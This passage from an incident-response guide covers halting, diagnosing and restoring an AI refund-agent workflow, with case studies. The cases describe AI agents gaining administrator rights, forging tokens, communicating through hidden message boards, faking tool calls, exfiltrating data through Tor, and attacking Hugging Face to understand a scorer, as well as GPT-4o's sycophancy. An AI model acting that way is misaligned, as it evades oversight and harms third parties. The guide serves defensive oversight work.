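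The NCSC's interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026, also treats instructions as insufficient. Turner quotes its recommendation that "you should always be able to ‘pull the plug’" and halt the agents immediately. Turner adds that this may take more than stopping the AI process. Organisations should also be able to restrict network access quickly and break the connection between the agents and the model.

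This advice about agents is good, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. But a stop procedure also has to cover the ordinary software that carries out the agents' decisions. Otherwise, a retailer could follow all of the advice and the queue could still pay out $1,500.

### Stopping the refund workflow in order

Because the queue and the second agent can both pay without the first agent, the operator needs to close both payment routes before she turns to the agents themselves. The retailer has already settled who may order each step, as the NCSC recommended in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A workable order is:

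1. Hold the queue at the point of release, without emptying it. Note the time.
2. Have the payment company suspend the second agent's credential and close its open sessions. Ask for a list of refunds that the company has accepted but not yet sent, and cancel those that it can still stop.
3. Set the gateway to refuse requests from both agents. This keeps new payouts out of the queue and blocks any letters that the second agent sends through the gateway.
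4. Save dated copies of the queue, the second agent's job list, both agents' conversations, and the current instructions, policy and settings. Put the copies where neither agent's credentials work.
5. Disconnect the agents' machines from the network, except for the connection that carries their logs. Pause the agents and have an engineer copy the machines' memory and disks.
6. Switch off automatic restarts, scheduled jobs and any switching to another model. Then end both agents' processes.
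7. Replace every credential that either agent could have read. Leave the queue on hold.

Holding the queue and suspending a credential destroy no records, so the operator can do both before she saves any evidence. If an engineer first spent ten minutes copying memory while the queue kept running, about eight payouts worth $500 would go out.

Ending the processes can wait because it saves little money once both payment routes are closed, and it is the step most likely to destroy evidence. If no engineer is available, the operator can leave the machines paused and disconnected until morning. She should save the job list immediately, though, because the second agent's payments will start to fail when its credential stops working, and each failure may change the list.

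### Verifying the stop

The operator now has to confirm the stop from records that the agents don't control. Each record can miss something, so she needs several:

| Record | Evidence of a stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company's ledger | No new refunds and no refused attempts | Refunds through another provider, such as gift cards |
| Queue software | The same payouts as in the saved copy, with none released | Payments that bypass the queue |
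| Gateway log | No requests from either agent, including refused ones | Direct connections to other systems |
| List of processes on each machine | Neither agent running, even after the usual restart time | Copies on machines that nobody checked |
| Model vendor's usage record | No calls with the workflow's key | Calls with another key or to another vendor |
| Email service | No new letters to customers | Letters waiting in a separate mail queue |

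Refused attempts deserve as much attention as successful ones. If the payment company has refused three requests since the suspension, the suspension is protecting the money for now, but something is still sending requests, so the stop isn't yet complete.

How long the operator should watch depends on the slowest part of the workflow. At 50 payouts an hour, ten quiet minutes are good evidence that the normal flow has stopped. If payouts were still leaving at random moments, the probability of a gap that long would be e^(−50/6), or about 0.02%. But if the second agent waits an hour before its last retry, and the operator closed the controls at 01:35, a retry may not come until 02:35. She would learn almost nothing about that retry from ten quiet minutes. She should therefore watch for the full hour, plus two minutes for the difference between the clocks, and call the stop verified no earlier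 than 02:37. Until then, she can accurately say that the controls are closed and that she is still verifying the stop.

She can also test the controls directly. An engineer might send a clearly marked one-dollar request with the suspended credential and check that the payment company refuses it. If the request succeeds, the retailer loses a dollar but learns an hour sooner that the suspension isn't working.

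### What remained after two real stops

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how much can remain after the first agents stop. OpenAI describes these steps in July 2026:

| Date | Containment |
|---|---|
| First hours of 20 July | Responders ended six pods (groups of containers) that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created |
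| Later on 20 July | They blocked the hacking test from running, cut outbound network access, and closed off the package server that agents had exploited |
| 23 July | Staff reported all workloads involving the model family shut down, and locked the files that contain the models |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Responders found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, with little traffic |

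If responders had ended only the six pods, they would have left hundreds of message stores and 22 powerful accounts for other agents to find. They had just seen something similar happen on 19 July, when agents running a different model found a signing key and code for forging access tokens that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. The new agents used them to make an administrator token, which the server accepted. Revoking that token would have achieved little while the key still worked, because anyone with the key could make another. In such a case responders have to replace the key itself.

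Responders found a checkpoint on 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown. Its low traffic probably made it easy to overlook. A retailer might have a similar problem if a forgotten test copy of its refund agent were still using a live credential on a developer's computer. A search for unusually high activity would miss such a copy, so the operator should look for any activity.

OpenAI also benefited from preserving files before removing them. Agents had been using an outside storage account, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files OpenAI preserved from it. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in. This was one of the clues that connected the two investigations, and responders might have lost it if they had simply deleted everything.

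AISI stopped its agents much faster. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run of the test and isolated the relevant machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

AISI had a simpler task than OpenAI. It was dealing with 122 runs of one evaluation, while OpenAI had to trace a family of models through a large research environment in which agents had gained administrator rights. The one-hour figure is also measured from the alert. The agents had begun taking unauthorised actions on 25 July, up to three days before anyone knew about them.

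Ending the runs didn't remove what the agents had left on other people's systems. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. One agent had left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the material and notify affected users, although it reports no evidence of real-world harm. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, a total that covers more than the Hugging Face attack.

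A refund agent could leave behind notes in a shared memory, half-written letters or an altered policy document. If these stay in place, a restarted agent may read them and resume the old behaviour. The operator should copy them with the other evidence, then move them where the workflow can't access them.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

Stopping the workflow between two steps can cause new errors. Suppose the refund system pays a customer and records the payment in the orders database 20 seconds later. If the operator cuts the connection in between, the claim looks unpaid, and a member of staff may pay it again. At 50 payouts an hour, a stop at a random moment has about a 28% chance of leaving a payment unrecorded. The average cost per stop is therefore at most about $17, which is small compared with the loss of up to $3,000 an hour that a fault could cause.

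The retailer could avoid most of that cost if the payment company refused any second payment with the same reference. The duplicate on R-2042 suggests the company doesn't do this yet. In the meantime, staff can compare the ledger with the orders database before they handle the unfinished claims.

Other workflows are harder to interrupt safely. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, a sudden stop could leave some records in both and others in neither. Engineers often drain the system instead, letting the current step finish and starting nothing new. This works well when ordinary software completes the step, but if the suspect agent has to complete it, the extra time may allow further damage. Software outside the agent should therefore enforce a limit, perhaps 30 seconds, and then stop the work even if the step is unfinished. The operator also needs to know what she is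 draining, because letting the payout queue run empty would mean paying all 25 suspect refunds.

A stronger reason for caution is that other services may depend on the agent or its machine. The retailer's warehouse might use the refund agent's decisions to accept returned parcels, or its label printer might run on the machine the operator is about to disconnect. Either way, a disconnection that takes one second could leave lorries waiting at the warehouse gate in the morning.

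Computer security staff face the same trade-off. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't simply copy attackers' use of automation, because they risk breaking the systems they protect. The NCSC has drawn up a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is and automating the least risky actions first. Chismon says more research is still needed on how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action is in fact low-risk.

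Rating each stop measure in advance would also suit the refund workflow. Holding the queue and suspending one agent's credential affect a single service, and staff can reverse both within minutes, so the risk of breaking something is a poor reason to delay them. Disconnecting a shared machine or shutting down the model service could disrupt work unrelated to refunds. Before adding either to the night procedure, the retailer should list the services that depend on it and test the measure during a quiet working hour, with the owners of those services watching.

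## Finding the cause and explaining the state

Once the operator has closed the payment routes, she has time to find out why the refund agent went wrong. Nobody can repair the workflow properly without knowing the cause. Other people will also want to know what state the workflow is in, usually well before she has found the cause.

### Five steps to a diagnosis

In this example, the refund workflow has a new fault. The retailer's policy limits claims to 90 days. At 12:28 on a weekday, an accountant asks why a customer has received a refund for a coat she bought two years ago. The retailer has an alarm on the number of payouts, which has stayed at about 50 an hour, but none on the approval rate. At 12:30 the operator holds the queue. She then gets the payment company to suspend the second agent's credential, and she sets the gateway to refuse new payout requests.

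She can now work through five steps:

1. Find out when the fault began.
2. List everything that changed around that time.
3. Write down several explanations, including ones she doubts.
4. For each pair of explanations, look for a record that would differ between them.
5. Test the surviving explanation on a copy of the workflow.

To find when the fault began, she uses an ordinary database query to list the morning's claims with the age of each purchase. Since 09:00 the agent has approved 175 of 200 claims, or 87.5%, compared with its usual 70%. The number of payouts looked normal because the morning was quiet. Of the 175 approvals, 35 were for purchases more than 90 days old, totaling $2,100. The agent last refused such a claim at 08:57 and first approved one at 09:04, so the fault probably began between those times.

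Her list has four changes. The vendor moved the agent to a new version of its model at 02:00. An engineer renewed the queue's payment credential at 08:40, and another released a new version of the harness at 08:50. At 09:00 a colleague saved a new version of the refund policy.

The timing favours the policy edit, but a change can take effect long after somebody makes it. A new harness, for example, might keep using a stored copy of the policy until it next restarts. The operator therefore writes down what she should find under each explanation before she looks:

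| Explanation | What she should find if it is true | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The new model ignores the limit | Late claims approved from 02:00 | The new model refused every late claim until 08:57 |
| Someone stole a payment credential | Payouts with no request at the gateway or no claim behind them | All 35 payouts match a request and a customer's claim |
| Customers hid instructions in their claims | Odd text in the late claims | 35 different customers and ordinary text |
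| The new harness supplies the wrong policy | Text in the agent's prompt that differs from the current document | The two texts are identical |
| The edit damaged the policy | A limit in the prompt before 09:00 and none afterwards | Exactly this |

She should first check whether the credential was stolen, although theft isn't the most likely explanation. If a thief had the credential, holding the queue might not protect the money, and every other check could wait.

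The records are weaker against the model than they look. In Anthropic's faults of 2025, the model's behaviour changed without any change that a customer could see, and something similar could have happened at 09:00 by coincidence. A test on a copy can settle this. An engineer sets up the workflow with no access to payments or email and gives it the 35 late claims three times, each time with a different policy:

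| Policy given to the copy | Decisions on the 35 late claims |
|---|---|
| Version in force at 08:59 | Refuses all 35 |
| Version saved at 09:00 | Approves all 35 |
| Version saved at 09:00, with the time limit put back | Refuses all 35 |

The first result shows that today's model still applies a time limit when it has one. The third separates the effect of the missing sentence from the effect of anything else the colleague changed in the same edit. The engineer should also include some claims within the limit, because a copy that refused everything would pass the first and third tests. She should repeat each run a few times, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

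Real results are often less clear. The policy change and the model change may have caused the fault together, if the old model would have questioned a refund policy with no time limit and the new one doesn't. If the vendor still offers the old version, the engineer can test this by running it with the 09:00 policy. Restoring the limit would stop the losses either way, but the retailer would also learn from the test whether its new model is less likely to notice a gap in its instructions.

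### How a human diagnosis made matters worse

A person's diagnosis is independent of the suspect model, but it can still be wrong. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* against Knight Capital, an American trading firm, concerns an error on 1 August 2012 in the firm's automated order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC found that the router sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

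Knight had installed new code in the router a few days earlier. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had failed to copy it to one of the servers, and nobody checked. That server still had an old function the firm no longer meant to use. Certain orders triggered the function, which couldn't detect when it had filled them.

As the losses mounted, staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. Orders arriving at those servers then triggered the old function too, which made the problem worse.

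The trouble began when the firm started using the new code. Either a fault in that code, which was the natural suspect, or a copy missing from one server could have caused trouble at that moment. Counting orders by server could have shown which was the cause, because faulty new code would send runaway orders from every server that had it, while a missing copy would send them from only one. Switching off the whole router would have worked in either case.

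The same is true for the retailer. Holding the payout queue protects the money whatever the cause, but restoring last week's harness helps only if the harness is at fault. The operator should therefore keep the hold in place while she diagnoses the fault, and try any repair on the copy first, one change at a time.

### When there is too much to read

A person could read the 35 late claims in under an hour. The investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had far more to read. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents. At a minute per action, one person would need more than seven working weeks to read them all. Investigators use other models to read the evidence, which answers the reasonable objection that when people can't read it themselves, diagnosis is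 impossible without help from the model under investigation.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company ran analysis agents over its log of the attack. These agents used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run. They rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

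Hugging Face first tried commercial models through their vendors' services. The safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. A refund log would seldom trigger these filters, but the retailer should still check in advance whether its second model will accept the kind of evidence it may be given.

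The attackers encrypted some of their commands and split them into pieces, and GLM-5.2 deciphered most of these commands. This is a good job for a model because investigators can check whether a deciphered command makes sense, and Hugging Face could compare the attackers' actions with its own platform logs. Answers about why an agent acted are harder to check.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated those questions separately over six days at OpenAI's offices, and describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

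The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. For each kind, they listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The investigators then read a selection. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit and produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators couldn't read closely either.

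The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions to their test tasks. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up their main message board on 8 July, three days before the break-in, so a wish for the answers explains little of the attack. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, guarding the answers more closely would have left most of their motive in place.

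### Errors by the second model

GPT-5.6 Sol also made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

In a subtler error, the analysis agent didn't make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive. The attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless description. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other attacking agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they aren't confident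 they would have caught one.

People who read such an analysis can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without properly checking the evidence against it. In laboratory experiments that Dietrich Manzey and colleagues published in 2012, some people followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis of a technical fault without checking the readings that contradicted it, and others followed it even after looking at those readings. Telling operators to check the evidence may therefore not be enough, and it helps if they write down their own explanation before they read the model's.

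AI assistants for diagnosing software faults are already in use, but there is little evidence that they find the right cause. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an assistant at Amazon Web Services that reads each new incident ticket, consults the team's runbooks (written instructions for handling known faults), searches logs and posts a first assessment. Over 17 weeks it handled 232 tickets for a team of eight engineers. It typically posted its first comment within 36 seconds, at a cost of about one cent.

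The study measured how long the team took to resolve tickets, but not how long they took to diagnose them. For automatic alarms, the average resolution time fell from almost 13 days in the third week to less than one in the eighth. It rose above eight days again in two of the nine weeks in the second half of the study. There was no comparison team, so the assistant's contribution is unclear. An assessment that arrives in 36 seconds is useful as a list of things to check, but it could easily become the only explanation anyone considers.

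### What makes a second model independent

A second model is useful as a check to the extent that its errors have different causes from those of the suspect. It can share at least four things with the suspect:

| Shared with the suspect | Error that could affect both | Example from the Hugging Face investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | The same blind spots and habits | GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the attacking agents |
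| Context, the text that a model has in front of it | The reader adopts the suspect's view of events | GPT-5.6 Sol read the agents' reasoning and often took their side |
| Data | Missing or false records mislead both | About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls |
| Maker | Similar training produces similar errors | OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol and the model that ran most of the agents |

Hugging Face's choice was better on weights and maker, but partly by luck, because the company didn't yet know which model the attackers were using and thought it might be a freely available one. When investigators don't know which model is the suspect, they can give the evidence to two models from different makers and examine where they disagree.

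In the refund case, the data the operator gives the model matters most. If she gives the 09:00 policy to a model from another company, it will find that all 175 approvals complied. If she gives the refund agent's own model the 08:59 policy and the purchase dates, it will probably find the 35 late claims.

The faked tool calls show how hard it can be to get reliable data. Some agents had learned to tamper with the software that ran their commands, so that a transcript recorded one command while something else ran. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were obvious, small-scale tests. But their first search for deception missed them, and a later search aimed at tampering still missed some, including one by the agent that had founded the main message board.

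The choice of evidence can also mislead. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators asked for more, and OpenAI's broader search brought the total to about 1,300.

To check whether this larger set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but could not place the last one. This was a sensible test because it started from a different record, so it could reveal missing transcripts that a closer reading of the existing ones could not. They also estimated the time of each action and compared 20 estimates with exact times from OpenAI's systems. Most were accurate to within minutes, although errors elsewhere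 could reach several hours.

The retailer can borrow this approach. Suppose finding a different fault requires judgement, such as deciding whether customers' photographs really show damaged goods, and a second model marks 35 of 175 approvals as wrong. The operator should look at all 35 herself, along with a random sample of the other 140. A sample of 30 would have a 92% chance of including at least one wrong approval if the model had missed ten, but only a 38% chance if it had missed two, so a sample with no errors would not rule out a few misses. She should check each approval against the photograph and the order, because the model's summary may omit an important detail.

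The people who direct the second model may also lack independence. OpenAI set the scope of the METR investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted the computing credit. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but disclose that wanting to keep companies willing to invite outsiders affected some of their judgement calls. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. For a refund fault, an engineer from another team would probably be independent enough.

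### The state statement

The state statement gives customer service, the duty manager and everyone else involved the same facts. It has six fields, each with a source and a time:

- *Doing now* covers what the workflow is doing at the time of writing.
- *Done* covers its actions since the fault began, and the cause if a test has confirmed it.
- *Can still do* covers the powers that the workflow keeps, whether or not it is using them.
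- *Pending* covers work that has started and not finished.
- *Unknown* covers open questions, with the person who is looking into each.
- *Next decision* names a choice, the person who will make it and the deadline.

Here is the operator's statement for 13:15:

| Field | State of the refund workflow at 13:15 | Source and time |
|---|---|---|
| Doing now | No refunds are leaving. The first agent is reading claims but can't queue payouts. | Payment company's ledger, 13:12; gateway log, 13:13 |
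| Done | Approved 175 claims from 09:00 to 12:30. Of these, 35 ($2,100) were past the 90-day limit, and 30 of the 35 ($1,800) have gone out. A policy edit at 09:00 removed the limit. | Orders database and ledger, 12:55; test on a copy, 13:05 |
| Can still do | First agent: read claims and orders. Second agent: write to customers. Neither can pay. | Gateway settings, 13:10; refused test payment, 12:50 |
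| Pending | 25 payouts on hold ($1,500), five of them past the limit ($300). 43 claims await a decision. | Queue, 13:10; claims system, 13:14 |
| Unknown | Have customers had letters promising the five late refunds on hold? Does any other workflow use the edited policy? | Customer service will check the letters by 13:45; the engineer will check other workflows by 14:00 |
| Next decision | Whether staff may release the 20 valid payouts on hold | Duty manager, by 14:00 |

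A shorter message might read "We have identified a policy issue with refunds and paused payments." That is true, but a customer service manager who read it wouldn't know whether customers have already received money they weren't due, or what to say to someone whose refund is on hold.

Writing the statement can also expose a gap in the response. The third row shows that the second agent can still write to customers, possibly to tell them that refunds are coming. The operator should block those letters at the gateway straight away and correct the row.

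The times matter because the facts go out of date. If payouts were still leaving at 50 an hour, a figure 20 minutes old could be wrong by about 17 payouts. Readers need the sources to judge how far to trust each entry, so the operator should mark any entry that rests only on the agent's account as unchecked.

People under pressure tend to leave out what they don't know, because admitting it feels like admitting failure. But if a statement doesn't mention letters, readers will probably assume there is no problem with them. The operator should send a first statement within minutes of the hold, even if the cause and most of the totals are still unknown. At 12:40 she could already have reported that she had held the queue and that some refunds had broken the time limit.

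### Facts that didn't reach the right people

Poor information sharing weakened OpenAI's response before the Hugging Face break-in. Around 26 May 2026, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Responders found such messages again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or the significance of the messages.

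The repairs of those two days were based on what the leaders did know, that agents had gained administrator control of a server. Staff removed a shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. These repairs were reasonable for a break-in, but they didn't stop the agents from communicating. On 8 July agents began leaving messages in folder names on the rebuilt server, using only the permissions they needed to install software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the new message board, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

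A state statement on 27 June could have given the leaders the missing facts. It would have listed agents exchanging messages through the package server under "doing now", and the contents of the messages and the number of agents reading them under "unknown". Anyone approving the restart on 7 July would then have had a reason to ask whether the agents could still communicate. OpenAI doesn't explain why the information didn't reach the leaders, and they might have restarted the tests anyway, but they would have known they were dealing with cooperating agents rather than a faulty server.

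Information also moved slowly between the two companies. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered the link only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the Hugging Face credentials among the files OpenAI had preserved (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's evidence also contained the network name of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account that the agents had used.

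If the companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have found the connection from the server's name alone three days earlier, before the agents' last known attack on OpenAI's own systems. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found the name by then. Its public notice included no server names, accounts or credentials, which is understandable during an investigation, but investigators can exchange them privately.

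The retailer should likewise send the payment company a fuller state statement than the one it gives customer service. This statement should list the references of the 30 late payouts and the identifiers of the credentials used to make them, so that the company can search its own records for other such payouts.

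## Keeping the work going and returning the AI to service

At 13:15 on the day of the policy fault, 20 valid refunds are on hold and 43 claims need a decision. On a normal day, about 72 new claims arrive every hour. The operator has already found the cause, so the agent could be back in service soon. With a harder fault, the retailer might have to pay refunds some other way for days.

### Five forms of fallback

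A fallback can repeat the fault it is meant to avoid. Another company's model would have done so that morning if it had used the same damaged policy.

| Fallback | Faults it could share with the suspended agent | Time to start |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model or its instructions | Damaged policy, harness faults, hidden instructions in claims | Minutes, if the vendor still offers the version and staff saved the settings |
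| Different model | The same, and perhaps similar blind spots | Minutes if staff have tested it on refunds, otherwise days |
| Fixed rules in ordinary software | Wrong order data; a wrong rule copied from the damaged policy | Minutes, if the rules exist and are up to date |
| People | Damaged policy, wrong order data | An hour or more to call them in |
| Suspending the service | None, but nobody gets a refund | Immediately |

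If the operator doesn't yet know the cause, fixed rules and people are the safest choices. A rule that pays for unopened items within 90 days ignores what a customer writes in the claim, so a hidden instruction can't affect it. A trained clerk might read the damaged policy but would probably remember there used to be a time limit.

Microsoft's design guidance suggests similar fallbacks for an AI system that is too uncertain to act, such as an older technology, a simpler version of the model or a person. It recommends switching at a set level of uncertainty. That trigger could fail here, because an agent following a damaged policy may not be uncertain. The guidance is more useful on how hand-offs to people go wrong. The signal may come too late, or the person may not know how to take over or what to do next.

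### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring an earlier version is most useful when the trouble began with an update. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version.

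The full rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI went back to the old version before it fully understood the cause of the fault. It didn't need a diagnosis to do this, because the fault had arrived with the update and the old version had a record of use without it. On 2 May OpenAI still had only an early assessment that several changes which looked beneficial separately may have done harm together. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

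All the parts of a workflow have to match after a rollback. Replit's *Data recovery* warns that restoring a database doesn't roll back the application's code, or vice versa. Replit keeps 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the customer's plan, so if a fault goes unnoticed for a month, there may be no good copy left. The retailer should save the model version, instructions, policy and harness settings together as a dated set, and check that the set still runs.

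### How much work people can take over

Suppose a fault takes three days to fix. The retailer has twelve trained people on duty each day, and each can pay 48 refunds in an eight-hour shift. That is one every ten minutes, including time spent on claims they refuse. Together they pay

12 × 48 = 576 refunds a day.

The agent normally pays 1,200 a day, so the backlog grows by 624 a day. After three days it reaches 1,872, worth about $112,000. Keeping up would take 25 people. If the twelve are the whole team and each works five days a week, fewer than nine are on duty on an average day, and the backlog grows by about 790 a day.

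Customers' waits grow along with the backlog. If staff pay refunds in order of arrival, a customer who claims *t* days into the outage has 624*t* refunds ahead of hers and waits

624*t* / 576 = 1.08*t* days.

If the retailer promises refunds within three days, it will break that promise for anyone who claims more than about 66 hours into the outage, even if nobody makes a mistake. The retailer can calculate this on the first morning, which leaves more than two days to borrow staff or warn customers.

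The backlog can also reduce the team's capacity. If a quarter of the 1,872 waiting customers phone on the third day and each call takes five minutes, the calls use 39 hours, or about 40% of the team's working time. Sending each customer a message with a realistic date would probably save more time than it takes.

### What to serve first

Refunds don't all take ten minutes. Suppose that 600 of the day's 1,200 are simple and take 4 minutes, 480 are ordinary and take 12, and 120 involve a dispute and take 32. The average is still ten minutes, but the order of work now makes a large difference:

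| Order of work | Refunds paid each day | Added to backlog each day |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 576 | 624 |
| Simple refunds first, then ordinary ones | 880 | 320 |
| The same, but two people work only on disputes | 830 | 370 |
| Fixed rules pay the simple refunds; people take the ordinary ones | 1,080 | 120 |

Staff time is scarce, so it should go where each minute prevents the most harm. A sensible order is to start with urgent claims, where the customer badly needs the money or a legal deadline is close. Simple refunds come next, because when waiting harms customers equally, handling the quickest claims first reduces the total harm. The remaining claims follow, with a few people reserved for disputes, which staff would otherwise never get to.

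The last row shows why the retailer should keep a set of fixed rules even if its agent makes them seem outdated. Rules that handle half the refunds would reduce the backlog as much as hiring several more people. Somebody has to maintain the rules, though, and staff should check a sample of the payments in case a rule is wrong.

### Whether people can still do the work

These figures hold only if staff work as fast as they did before the agent took over. If each person now handles only 36 refunds a day, the backlog grows by 768 a day instead of 624. Evidence from other fields suggests that such a slowdown is a reasonable worry, though that evidence is weaker than some accounts imply.

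The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 after it. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

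The comparison isn't randomised, and other things besides the use of AI changed between the two periods. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

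Another figure in the study supports the critics. In the later period, doctors working with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the pace of work had changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI use and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors showed no significant change either, although some did few examinations in the last phase.

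Both results may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. On the first morning of a fallback, though, the retailer's staff will be more like the Polish doctors, because they will have relied on the agent until the day before. Sánchez (2026) treats before-and-after findings like the Polish one as signals that need further testing in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and that seems about right.

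Aviation research suggests that when people take over from automation, keeping track of the task is a bigger concern than manual skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even though few practised without automated guidance. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, and only one completed the navigation tasks without a significant error.

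The pilots also had difficulty diagnosing faults. When the researchers made one altimeter give a false reading, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who hadn't checked. The researchers tested each pilot once and had no earlier results for comparison, so they can't prove that automation caused these weaknesses. Still, after a year of watching the agent, a refund clerk may likewise remember which buttons to press but be slower to notice that a claim doesn't make sense.

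The retailer's engineers need a similar skill, because they may have to debug the harness without AI help. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 84.7% used AI for debugging and 64.2% named skill degradation as a problem. The same share reported significant learning benefits. People evidently see both effects, but the survey recorded opinions and didn't measure skill loss, so it can't show which effect is larger.

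Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Yao argues that two programmers may submit the same work even though one uses AI to learn faster and the other uses it to avoid practising. The data are consistent with this difference showing up in tests that ban AI. An engineer's usual output, produced with AI, is therefore weak evidence of how well she would manage without it when the AI is suspected of causing a fault.

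### Proving that the work can continue for 24 to 72 hours

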